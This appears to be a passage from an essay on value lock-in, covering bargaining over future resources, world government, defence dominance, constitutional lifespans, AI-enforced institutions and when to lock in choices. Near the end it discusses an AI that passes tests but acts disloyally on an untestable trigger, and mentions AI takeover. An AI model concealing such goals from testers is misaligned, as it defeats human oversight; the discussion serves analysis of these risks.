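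*What is malevolence?* likewise predicts that people in power are substantially more likely than the general population to behave malevolently. It adds that the risk would be significant even if they were no more malevolent than average, because the traits involved are fairly common.

*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* is more hopeful. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what someone would want if they knew far more and had thought for far longer. The essay argues that a dictator's vices would not make the result worse than the extrapolated values of a random non-human mammal or a current AI chatbot. That may be right, but Garfinkel's condition is much harder to meet because it compares the dictator's choice with the default. The argument also depends on the dictator doing this reflection, and someone who enjoys other people's fear has little reason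 to start.

Concentrated power would be a problem even if the rulers were ordinary people. Suppose one person in a thousand would arrive at the right values. If rulers were picked at random, a single ruler would have a 0.1 percent chance of being such a person, a council of ten would have about a 1 percent chance of including at least one, and an assembly of a thousand would have about a 63 percent chance. A member with the right values could argue or bargain with the rest.

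Forethought argues that seeking power for oneself would achieve very little, even for someone who thinks that nobody else will ever share their values. In its example, a person who increased their power a hundredfold would secure only about a millionth of the value that total control would bring. They could probably do more good by acting on the assumption that many people's values will converge, because small improvements to a future like that are worth much more.

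### How bargaining could give each side most of what it wants

Forethought thinks a mostly great future is more likely to come from trade than from general agreement. Some minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, would have to reach the right values and want to act on them, and the others would have to be willing to trade with it.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 galaxies to share. The Homebodies mainly want the Milky Way, where they would build a peaceful society of free and happy people. Having it to themselves is worth 95 of a possible 100 points to them, and the other 999 galaxies together are worth 5. The Expanders want as many happy minds as possible and value every galaxy equally, at 0.1 points each.

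| Arrangement | Homebodies' points | Expanders' points |
|---|---|---|
| The groups split every galaxy equally | 50 | 50 |
| The Homebodies take the Milky Way and the Expanders take the rest | 95 | 99.9 |
| A Homebody majority keeps the Milky Way and bans settlement beyond it | 95 | 0 |
| The groups divide the galaxies by trade, but someone carries out threats that ruin 50 of the Expanders' galaxies | 95 | 44.9 |

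Trade gives each group nearly everything because the groups want different things. The Expanders can gain from trade even if they are weak. If they would get only 1 percent of every galaxy without a deal, the Homebodies would have 99 points and would refuse to give up all the other galaxies. But the Homebodies would lose nothing by taking the whole Milky Way and 80 percent of the other galaxies, and the Expanders would go from 1 point to about 20. If the Expanders accepted slightly less than that, both groups would gain.

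Trade achieves much less when both groups' values grow in proportion to resources. Suppose a second group of Expanders wants to fill space with a different kind of mind, and each group considers the other's favourite worthless. An equal split gives each 50 points, and swapping galaxies can't improve on it. Both could gain only from a hybrid. If a third kind of mind were 80 percent as good by both standards, they could fill every galaxy with it and get 80 points each. Forethought doubts that such hybrids will be common when each side's ideal is very specific. It notes that two believers who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

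This limit matters because, under the right values, additional resources may keep adding value. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of the people whose preferences work this way. If altruists ended up with 1 percent of the resources and everyone else used the rest for things of no value, the future would achieve only 1 percent of its potential.

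Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to get concessions from someone who does. In the last row of the table, a ruined galaxy is ten times as bad for the Expanders as a well-used one is good, so they lose more than half of their points because of the 50 ruined galaxies. If a ruined galaxy were a hundred times as bad, the Expanders would rather nobody had settled space. Forethought thinks people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires large sacrifices.

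The way groups settle disagreements can also block the best futures. In the example, a ban on settlement leaves the Homebodies no worse off than the trade would, so a mild distaste for the Expanders' way of life could persuade them to vote for the ban. People may also vote to show loyalty to their own side. Timing matters too, because while people are still fairly poor by future standards, many of them can get most of what they want with few resources. Once they are immensely rich, they may want more of everything and be much harder to satisfy.

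MacAskill wrote in 2022 that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 percent of what it could be. After studying the arguments about convergence and trade, he now puts it at 5 to 10 percent. This is a personal estimate for the future as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a choice made now would be better than the default. But if trade is the best hope for a good future, a faction that fixed the future before the others could bargain would remove most of that hope.

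### What the people of 1700 would have fixed

Anyone who wants to lock in present values has to explain why the people of 1700 should not have locked in theirs. Educated people in 1700 could have cited religion, law and philosophy in support of their values, and could truthfully have said that they knew more than their ancestors. They might have made slavery and the subordination of women permanent if they had been able to. *Value forecasting* points out that opinion on issues such as interracial marriage has changed quickly within living memory. People in 2300 may see our values much as we see those of 1700.

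In 1700, women, the poor and enslaved people had little say in public debate. Many more people have a say today, and we have more evidence of how often confident people turn out to be wrong. But farm animals and people not yet born still can't speak for themselves, and Forethought observes that most people don't act as if they were deeply ignorant about morality or eager to learn more. AI may soon let people reflect far more than any earlier generation could, which is a reason to reflect before locking in any decisions.

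The record also gives us a reason to lock in fewer judgments. If each of ten major judgments independently has an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 11 percent. A generation that locked in a single judgment of which it was justifiably 99 percent sure would take much less risk.

The best reply to the argument from 1700 is that some judgments may deserve that much confidence. The rejection of slavery is the obvious example. Enslaved people resisted slavery and its defenders held false beliefs, which is evidence against it that doesn't depend on modern opinion. Utilitarians, Kantians and most religious believers reject slavery for different reasons, so the judgment would probably survive even if one of their theories were wrong.

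People in 1700 could have known this too. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a petition against slavery that appealed to the Golden Rule. Most of their contemporaries missed evidence that was available to them.

A judgment is more trustworthy if it survives the correction of factual mistakes and if the people it disadvantages accept it when they are free to speak. Certainty is a weaker guide, since people in 1700 felt certain of much that we now reject. The rejection of slavery does well on both counts, while views about the ideal size of the population do much worse, partly because people who never exist can't object to them.

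Even a generation that permanently banned slavery would face the hard question of whether the ban would cover digital minds designed to be willing servants. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that owning a being with moral status may be wrong even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. Americans, at least, haven't settled the question, since many who think sentient AIs would deserve respect don't favour giving them legal rights.

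## What it takes to make a choice hold

A ban on slavery meant to be permanent would last only while nobody who wanted slaves had the power to overturn it. A slave-owning rival might conquer the country that passed the ban, or grow rich enough to dominate it. The country's own people might also repeal the ban, or leave it on the books and stop enforcing it. Anyone who wants to settle something for the distant future has to deal with both foreign and domestic threats.

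Pressure from rivals can look weak today. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and more energy would help them compete. He suspects that technology has changed too quickly for rivals to exploit such mistakes. A practice that succeeds under one technology needs time to spread, and the next technology usually arrives before it can. If progress slowed, successful practices could have time to spread, and people would then need some way to hold competition back.

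### A government for the whole world

A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that help whoever adopts them but harm everyone in the long run. Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Political units have grown from foraging bands to cities, empires and superpowers, which may make a world state seem like the natural next step, but it would have to last as well as form. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a world government that held together for a million years would cover a thousandth of that time.

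Countries might form a world government voluntarily. They already coordinate a good deal without one. For example, very different countries have similar rules on human cloning. But global bodies generally can't use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it concludes that they are trying to build weapons. The push for a world state might also come from somewhere unexpected. Someone in AD 600 asking which power would unite the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered Persia and Byzantium, and would have missed the rise of Islam.

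The alternative is conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 percent to perhaps 95. That would require a much bigger lead than Britain's. Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15 percent to about 76. But if only one nuclear power could block missiles, it might conquer the others without being much richer. Weapons can also protect weak countries. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of the influence.

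### Why rivals fail to agree

People can sometimes restrain competition without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot along each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best places. They policed the system themselves. Countries have done something similar by limiting the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

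War is a useful example of how agreements fail, because both sides would usually do better to agree on the likely result without fighting. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon's account of why they don't. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by going to war. If both think the stronger country has a 60 percent chance of winning, it can expect 50 points from war and the weaker country can expect 30. Any deal that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 points would be better for both than war.

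The deal can fail if each side has private information. Suppose the stronger country knows about a new weapon and puts its chance of winning at 75 percent, while the weaker one thinks that chance is only 50 percent. The stronger country now wants at least 65 points, and the weaker one will give up no more than 60. They fight, although both would have been better off sharing what they knew and reaching a deal. Sharing is hard because proof of what a country knows may be useful to an enemy. If the United States tried to prove it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, it might reveal how to prevent the retaliation.

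Cryptography might help with this. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and countries might one day use such methods to disclose only the facts that matter for a bargain. Reliable lie detectors could let leaders prove how determined they are. Assadi thinks people would pay a lot for technology that made them easier to trust, but he warns that technology may improve deception just as much.

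Even countries that agree on all the facts may be unable to commit themselves to a deal. Suppose the weaker country hands over territory worth 60 of 100 points, and this raises the stronger one's chance of winning a later war to 80 percent. That war would be worth 70 points to the stronger country and only 10 to the weaker one, so the stronger country could demand at least 10 points more. The weaker country would end up with between 10 and 30 points. It can get 30 by fighting now, so it has little reason to sign.

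As one remedy, Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke the treaty. If a country would gain 20 points by cheating, a deposit of 25 makes cheating a net loss, as long as the holder of the money is neutral and can tell who has cheated.

Rivals might also jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement even if the parties later changed their minds. But each side would have to trust that the other hadn't sabotaged the design. The Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent to expert judges, shows how hard sabotage could be to detect. In 2015 the contestants wrote software for a fictional disarmament treaty. The winner's program could mistake an object containing very little nuclear material for a real warhead, so a country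 could have got credit for dismantling fakes.

Similar ideas come up in discussions of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which here means AI that can do almost any work at least as well and as cheaply as people. Forethought suggests that two countries could sign a treaty that binds them indefinitely if each could verify that all the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly by showing each other their code. Assadi is not convinced, because the systems may understand their own neural networks little better than we understand our brains.

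People would agree more easily if they had less reason to fight. Prosperity makes a neighbour more tempting to rob, but it also makes people more satisfied with what they have. Assadi cites work by Garfinkel finding that satisfaction grows fast enough for conflict to lose its appeal. But this is a fact about present human psychology, and future decision-makers may never feel they have enough.

### When defending is much easier than attacking

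People with a strong enough defensive advantage would not need to rule their rivals or reach an agreement with them. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Before the early modern period, farmers couldn't reach the most isolated islands, so foragers there kept their way of life.

A defensive advantage can end when technology improves. Forethought notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways around them. Such an advantage can therefore protect a choice permanently only if it lasts until there are no important weapons left to invent.

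The division of outer space might be a choice that holds. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims one first can keep it indefinitely, and the initial division would shape what came afterwards, even if people later traded. Allocating systems first come, first served would favour the most powerful groups of the time, while an auction would favour the richest. The division could come surprisingly early. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to launch small probes at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

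In the very long run, distance would protect what people hold better than any weapon. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites a prediction that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will leave only a few dozen nearby galaxies within reach. Anyone who controlled all of those galaxies by then would never meet an outsider again.

This doesn't settle who would win a war in space before then. Carlsmith, who says he isn't an expert on the physics, is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defenders would win. The commenter who put the chance at about 80 percent estimated that failing to restrain agents that want only growth would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 percent. A group would also have to survive until defenders gained the advantage, which would take the patience that Christiano and Shulman describe.

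A defensive advantage protects whatever is already in place, so a cruel regime would be as safe as a kind one. This advantage also makes it harder for humanity to choose as a whole. Finnveden and colleagues count it as a lock-in event if independent groups settle space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible.

### A lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future

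Assadi turns these possibilities into a simple calculation. Suppose competition always prevails when there is no world government, no strong coordination among several powers and no strong defensive advantage. An evolutionary future must then be at least as likely as the absence of all of them together. By the ordinary rule for combining probabilities,

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

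If these probabilities were 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the bound would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and Assadi gives no estimate. He wants to show how confident people must be to dismiss the possibility. To get the bound below 1 percent, someone would have to be 99 percent sure of one of these safeguards, or about 79 percent sure of each even if the earlier ones had failed. That last condition is demanding, because whatever prevents a world government, such as deep mistrust, might prevent strong treaties too.

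The true probability could be higher than the 21 percent bound, because a world government might fail to restrain competition or might collapse. If competition still won in a fifth of the cases with at least one safeguard, the total would rise to about 37 percent. But the bound assumes that competition always wins when there are no safeguards. It might not, for example if the practices that gain power happen to be ones that people would have chosen anyway. If competition won in only 80 percent of the cases without safeguards, the bound would fall to about 17 percent.

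The calculation also leaves out extinction and AI takeover, either of which could happen first. Assadi adjusts for this by multiplying the result by the chance that neither happens. If that chance were 90 percent, a result of 21 percent would fall to about 19 percent.

It's harder to say how much anyone could reduce the risk. If a great effort lowered the chance of no world government from 0.7 to 0.65, the original bound would fall by only 1.5 percentage points. Assadi expects value erosion to be harder to reduce than more sudden dangers, since people who worry about it tend to think deliberate decisions have limited influence on history.

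### Copying goals without losing anything

Even a government with no rivals can change its mind, and so can its successors. *AGI and Lock-in* considers why past regimes changed. Some lost wars, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after 12 years. Some fell to rebellions or adopted new values along with new technology. Others changed when a leader died and someone with different views took over. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Anders Sandberg's analysis indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both may be right, since most dictators might lose power for reasons other than ageing, while the most durable regimes still depended on who came next.

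Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, but they barely discuss whether anyone would build such institutions.

Such an institution would first need to preserve its goals in enough detail. Writing preserves far too little, since we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a technology they never imagined. An institution could instead store a whole mind, either a detailed copy of a human brain or an AI that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders, and ask it about new cases as they arose.

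Computers can store such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting errors. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption each year, and a computer compares the copies annually and restores the majority version. With three copies, the majority is wrong in about one year in 3,400. With 21 copies, the chance that the majority is wrong even once in a million years is about one in 30 billion. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would have to spread them around the world.

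Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. At that rate, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. A well-prepared AI civilisation should do better, because most of these disasters kill by blocking out sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power.

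### Checking against the original

Bostrom worries that goals could change as minds learn, and an AI has to learn to act in a changing world. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and new experiences can change them. If AI values work the same way, learning could shift an AI's goals even if the computer stored all its data without error.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the institution could keep the original AI system unchanged and consult it about important decisions. It could also start several fresh copies, explain the situation to each one differently and let them argue about what to do. Less experienced copies could supervise those that had learned a lot, and the institution could regularly reset systems to an earlier state. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever people disagreed about the American constitution.

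Majority votes among copies would remove random drift, but they wouldn't help if the same argument persuaded every copy. A cautious institution could respond by keeping all its systems away from that argument, or by banning further philosophy and technological change. It could then preserve values that its own members would reject if they thought about them carefully, which should worry anyone who judges lock-in by what people would want after reflection.

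### Rulers who do not die

Caplan's problem of succession would disappear if rulers didn't have to die. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Advanced medicine might also let biological rulers live indefinitely. An immortal ruler could still change their views, but advanced technology might let people prevent that too. A religious zealot, for example, might alter their own mind so that no evidence could weaken their faith.

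Rulers who did die could design their successors. Most new minds may eventually be artificial, with preferences that somebody selected. Forethought thinks that a future dictatorship might therefore need little surveillance, since its citizens would sincerely approve of it. Even without a dictator, parents who could choose their children's values might end moral progress, if that progress depends partly on new generations growing up with fresh views.

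Watching people who hadn't been designed to agree would be expensive at first. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's, or greater, cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, using that much to watch one person all the time would cost nearly $88,000 a year. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After twenty years, the annual cost per person would be about $2,400 at the slower rate and about $1 at the faster rate.

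A government loyal to its founders' goals might not have to watch everyone so closely. If AI systems did all its essential work, including policing and defence, the public couldn't bring it down by refusing to cooperate. It might only have to stop people from building very destructive weapons or leaving for parts of space it didn't control.

### Turning a short hold on power into a long one

A ruler doesn't need all of this technology at the start. Forethought describes a world government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then forty, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

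Whether a government can stay in power forever depends on how quickly its risk of losing power shrinks. Suppose the risk is 10 percent in each period, the first period lasts ten years, and each period is twice as long as the one before. After ten periods, or more than 10,000 years, the government has a 35 percent chance of still being in power, but if the risk stays at 10 percent, it will eventually fall. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the government has about an 81 percent chance of lasting indefinitely.

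Leaders could start locking decisions in for ordinary selfish reasons. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could speed up technological and political change so much that human rulers would need unusually stable institutions just to stay safe during their own lifetimes. Once they had built those institutions, making them last much longer might take little extra effort. Rulers could also decide gradually what to preserve, so there might be no single moment when anyone could say the future had been locked in.

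In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a fall of exactly a third would shrink the typical distance by only about 18 percent. Because the estimate is an expected reduction, it could also mean a one in three chance that everything is settled by 2100 and a two in three chance that nothing is. The figure is a personal judgement, and it covers accidental lock-in as well as deliberate choices.

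### How long institutions have lasted so far

Past attempts to bind later generations have mostly been short-lived. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers nearly every independent state between 1789 and 2006 and counts 792 new constitutional systems. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years. The University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007) gives a typical lifespan of about 10 years in Africa and an average of 12.4 in Latin America.

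Elkins and colleagues find that a constitution's risk of ending falls with age. They suggest that people come to respect a document that has survived and learn to recognise when a leader is breaking it. If the risk stayed constant, with a half-life of nineteen years, only about one in 2,700 constitutions would reach the age of 217, as the American constitution had by 2006.

In their account, the main threat comes from leaders who want more power than the constitution allows, often during a war or another crisis. Brazil's president Getúlio Vargas, barred from re-election in 1938, declared the constitution void in 1937 and replaced it. Constitutions last longer when the public had a say in adopting them and when they are fairly easy to amend. A leader who can change a rule legally has less reason to throw out the whole document. Many constitutions have therefore survived partly because they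 allowed some choices to be changed.

A new constitution doesn't necessarily mean a new form of government. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844, the most of any country, yet its regime remained authoritarian throughout. New constitutions had a correlation of 0.53 with the ones they replaced across the 92 features that Elkins and colleagues recorded, so some of the old content usually survived. Counting replaced constitutions therefore exaggerates how quickly choices disappear. Even so, the record gives little reason to expect written rules to last for thousands of years while people have to enforce them.

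Large institutions may also decay gradually. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), Hanson points out that each change to a large piece of software tends to make its parts depend more on one another. Later changes then take more work, until people abandon the software and start again. Legal systems also grow more tangled, though governments occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms tend to grow more slowly. Hanson suggests that a world government without rivals might decay in a similar way.

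It matters how the risk of failure changes with age. Hanson notes that old firms don't seem to close at a higher rate than young ones, even though they grow more slowly. Ancient states may have decayed with time, as he takes a 2023 study to show. The constitutions in Elkins and colleagues' data became less likely to fail as they aged. A world government could follow any of these patterns.

Decay might not end a lock-in. When a firm becomes slow and wasteful, its competitors take its customers, but a world government would have no competitors. It could become steadily worse at everything except staying in power. So Hanson's argument gives more reason to doubt that a world government would stay competent than to expect it to fall.

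### Would AI systems keep their goals?

Hanson is also sceptical that AGI would make values permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he argues that immortality is not enough to keep values stable, since cities, clubs and nations can live indefinitely and their values still change a great deal. Software can also last forever, but people keep changing what it does, and it degrades. He accepts that an immortal power with stable values could lock in the future if it took over the world, but he sees little reason to expect this unless a single AI suddenly became far more capable than everyone else. In any case, he expects Earth's civilisation to meet rival aliens in roughly a billion years.

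The comparison with software is weaker than it looks. Software decays largely because people keep adapting it to new hardware and new users, and an institution could stop adapting its systems. But it would then have to keep the world around it from changing, or accept that those systems would become less and less suited to their work. This is why Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability on Earth for millions of years, which is compatible with complete stagnation.

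They are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals while learning and exploring. They know of no convincing argument that total stability is impossible, but they can't rule out every possible cause of drift. For example, an AI must define its goals using its own concepts, which may change as it learns. Testing could also miss a disloyal system that behaved perfectly until it saw something its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. Examining the system's internal workings might reveal its disloyalty, if anyone could interpret them well enough.

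To use an AI to make a choice hold, someone must first give it the intended goals, and methods for doing so are still unreliable. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of this problem. The AI needn't be smarter than people. Its makers could use slow and costly methods, because a dominant institution could ban less trustworthy competitors, and they might accept an AI whose values were only similar to their own. If they failed even at this, AI systems with other goals would probably end up in control, and their rule could be just as permanent.

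Carlsmith questions more broadly whether anyone could stop competition altogether. Selection happens at many levels, so a world government that had defeated every rival state would still contain competing departments, factions and ideas. He isn't sure what it would mean to end all of that competition.

Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. They present their arguments as robust only for the weaker claim that such stability has at least a 20 percent chance of being feasible. The record of constitutions and firms doesn't refute them, because none of those institutions could copy its founders. But that record does mean the case for extreme stability depends almost entirely on technology that nobody has tested over even one human lifetime.

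### The risk of preserving a tyranny

A method that can preserve a good choice can also preserve a terrible one. Caplan argued in a 2008 essay, which Assadi quotes, that a world tyranny could be much more stable than any past dictatorship. Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, but under a world tyranny there would be no outside society to compare with. The regime could let its science and economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime.

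People who try to create a better form of control may also not get the one they intended. Carlsmith warns against comparing unrestrained competition with one's favourite kind of central control, because the result might be totalitarian, or incompetent and stagnant, like a guild that keeps newcomers out of its trade. He still thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition.

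Hanson used to worry mainly that a world government would decay, destroy civilisation or forbid people to settle space. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad values. Better methods of governing would help such a government as much as a benevolent one.

Whether an attempt at control is worthwhile depends heavily on how bad failure would be. Suppose the default future is worth 30 points and the intended form of control is worth 80. If failure produces a dull, stagnant world worth 5, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above one in three. If failure produces a lasting tyranny worth −100, the chance must be above 72 percent. The people making the attempt are also likely to overestimate their chances, since few of them expect to create a tyranny.

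Assadi suggests that it may be better to promote agreements among several powers than a world government. Under such agreements, people can still compare their country with others and perhaps escape to one of them. But a country that is free enough to take them in may also be able to break the agreement.

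## When to lock in and when to wait

If competition or drift would produce a terrible future, people have a reason to lock in a better one at some point, but not necessarily as soon as possible. They may lose little by choosing later. The urgency depends on how much better they would choose after waiting, and on how likely they are to lose the chance.

### What waiting is worth

Economists studying wilderness preservation worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s. A government can build a dam later if it leaves a valley alone now, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this asymmetry should make a government more reluctant to build if it expects to learn more. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD credits all three with the idea of quasi-option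 value, which it defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Many economists shorten this to *option value*.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) presents a two-period version of the model. Suppose that in the second period the valley will be worth 50 points, and the dam will be worth either 80 or 30 with equal odds. The dam is worth 55 on average, so a government that had to decide today would build it. A government that waits will learn the dam's value, then build it if it is worth 80 and keep the valley if it is worth 30, for an average of 65. The option value is the difference, 10 points. Building now makes sense only if the dam would beat the valley by more than 10 points in the first period.

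For any two options A and B, the option value is

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. It is never negative, because people who learn something before choosing can always ignore it. It also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. But Fisher points out that waiting has value only if people learn from it and can still act on what they learn. A generation that postponed its decision and then gave the matter no more thought would gain nothing.

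The people who wait may not be the ones who learn. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, imagines someone with a 60 percent chance of using some resources well, when a later person would have an 80 percent chance. If good use is worth 1 and bad use 0, the first person should pass the resources on, and should accept a loss of up to 0.2 to do so.

### A rule for timing

The valley will still be there next year, but the chance to choose the long-run future may not be. Let V0 be the value of locking in a choice now and V1 the value of a better-informed choice later. Let D be the value of the default outcome, which follows if the opportunity closes before anyone has chosen, and let *h* be the chance that it does close. Waiting is then worth (1 − h)V1 + hD on average. If V1 is higher than both V0 and D, waiting is better when

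h < (V1 − V0)/(V1 − D).

The top of the fraction is what people gain by choosing later instead of now. The bottom is what they lose if they plan to choose later and then can't. The table shows how the threshold changes with the default when V0 is 50 and V1 is 70.

| Value of the default (D) | Waiting is better if the chance of losing the opportunity is |
|---|---|
| −100 | below 12% |
| 0 | below 29% |
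| 20 | below 40% |
| 45 | below 80% |
| 55 | anything at all |

Even when the default is worth nothing, people should wait if the opportunity is less than 29 percent likely to close. A bad default therefore makes lock-in urgent only if the opportunity is also at real risk of closing. In the last row, which illustrates Garfinkel's condition, the present generation would choose something worth 50 when the default is worth 55, so it loses nothing by missing its chance.

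The longer a generation waits, the more likely it is that the opportunity to choose will close. If the risk is 2 percent a year and a choice worth 70 would take thirty years of study, there is a 45 percent chance that the opportunity closes first. Waiting is too risky if the default future is worth 20, but acceptable if it is worth 45.

People can also decide one year at a time. Suppose each year of study adds one point to the value of the choice, the yearly risk is 2 percent and the default is worth 20. Another year is worthwhile as long as the expected gain, 0.98 points, exceeds 2 percent of the gap between the current choice and the default. That remains true until the choice is worth 69, after about nineteen years. As the choice improves, people have more to lose by not making it, so waiting eventually stops being worthwhile. MacAskill makes a similar point about philanthropy. Learning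 will slow down at some stage, and each generation that waits leaves less of the future to influence.

All this assumes that later choosers would do better. If they would choose something worth only 40 and the default is worth 20, delay can only lose value, and people who can lock in something worth 50 should do it now. A democracy that expected to fall to a dictator might reason this way. But we should be suspicious of a low estimate of V1, since the people of 1700 might well have expected us to choose worse than they would.

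In a stranger case, later people would choose a future worth 40, the default is worth 55, and a present choice is worth 50. The best outcome is then that nobody ever chooses. Waiting is better than choosing now only if the opportunity to choose is more than two-thirds likely to close before later people can use it.

### When rivals might choose first

So far, losing the opportunity has meant that the future stays open, but a rival could also lock in its own choice. Suppose the open default is worth 45, but in half the cases where a group loses its chance, a rival has locked in something worth 0. The average fallback is then worth 22.5, and waiting is better only if the group's chance of losing the opportunity is below about 42 percent, rather than 80 percent. Rivals can even make it better to lock in now when the open default is better than the group's own choice. With an open default worth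 55, the average fallback is worth 27.5, and the group should act now if its chance of losing the opportunity is above 47 percent.

But the rival can do the same calculation. Forethought notes that leaving one's values unprotected can look morally reckless, since a fascist regime might take over later, and that a fascist would feel the same about liberal democracy. Each side therefore has a reason to hurry, because the other's fear may lead it to lock in its own values first.

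Imagine two factions. If both wait, they later make a joint choice worth 70 to each. If only one rushes, it locks in a future worth 50 to itself and 0 to the other. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 25 on average. Waiting is the better bet for a faction only if it thinks the other is at least 56 percent likely to wait too. Moderate mistrust is therefore enough to start a race that leaves each with an average of 25, even though both prefer the joint choice worth 70.

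Reassurance could stop this race, because neither faction would have a reason to rush if each could inspect the other's preparations. Reassurance would not help if each faction valued its own lock-in at 80, because each would then do better by rushing whatever the other did. Somebody would then have to make rushing costly, for example with deposits like those Hovi and colleagues proposed for environmental treaties.

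Even cautious preparations can set off a race. Suppose a faction should wait as long as its chance of losing the opportunity to lock in its values is below 42 percent, and it currently puts that chance at 35 percent. It begins building the means to lock in, as insurance. Its rival notices and speeds up, which raises the chance to 45 percent. Because this is above the threshold, the faction now has good reason to lock in.

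Haste also tends to make the choice worse. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill recalls that Robert Kennedy, who helped handle the Cuban Missile Crisis, thought the Americans would probably have taken much more aggressive and riskier steps if they had had one day to decide instead of thirteen. If rushing cuts the value of the present choice from 50 to 35, the 42 percent threshold rises to 74 percent. People who expect haste to worsen the choice should therefore be more willing to wait, although fear may stop them from thinking about it.

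The current development of AI has some features of such a race. In the newsletter *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes companies and countries as "locked in a competition with one another". Clark says that commercial and geopolitical rivalries are drowning out concern for the human species as a whole. Most of these competitors want revenue or military strength and have no plan to lock in the long-run future. But the winner might be able to do so, so its rivals have to plan for that possibility.

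### Is AI the first and last opportunity?

In the third century BC, the statesman Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states immediately. He called the opportunity "the one moment in 10,000 ages" and warned that if the ruler waited, the feudal lords would form an unbeatable alliance. MacAskill uses the speech to show how easily people overrate the importance of their own time. The ruler did unify China, but his dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later. Li Si wasn't entirely wrong, though, because imperial rule lasted, with interruptions, for about two thousand years.

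The commenter who called AI humanity's first and last opportunity had a reason that Li Si lacked. On this view, AI will take control of the future one way or another, so people can shape the handover only once. The commenter thought this less likely than AI being one opportunity among several, but so much more important that most work on AI risk could reasonably assume it.

AI may not be the first opportunity to steer the very long run. Forethought suggests that the American founders might already have done so. If the United States leads the development of advanced AI and builds liberal principles into institutions that AI then enforces, some of the founders' values could last for an extremely long time. This hardly affects the timing rule, which depends on whether there will be another opportunity after AI.

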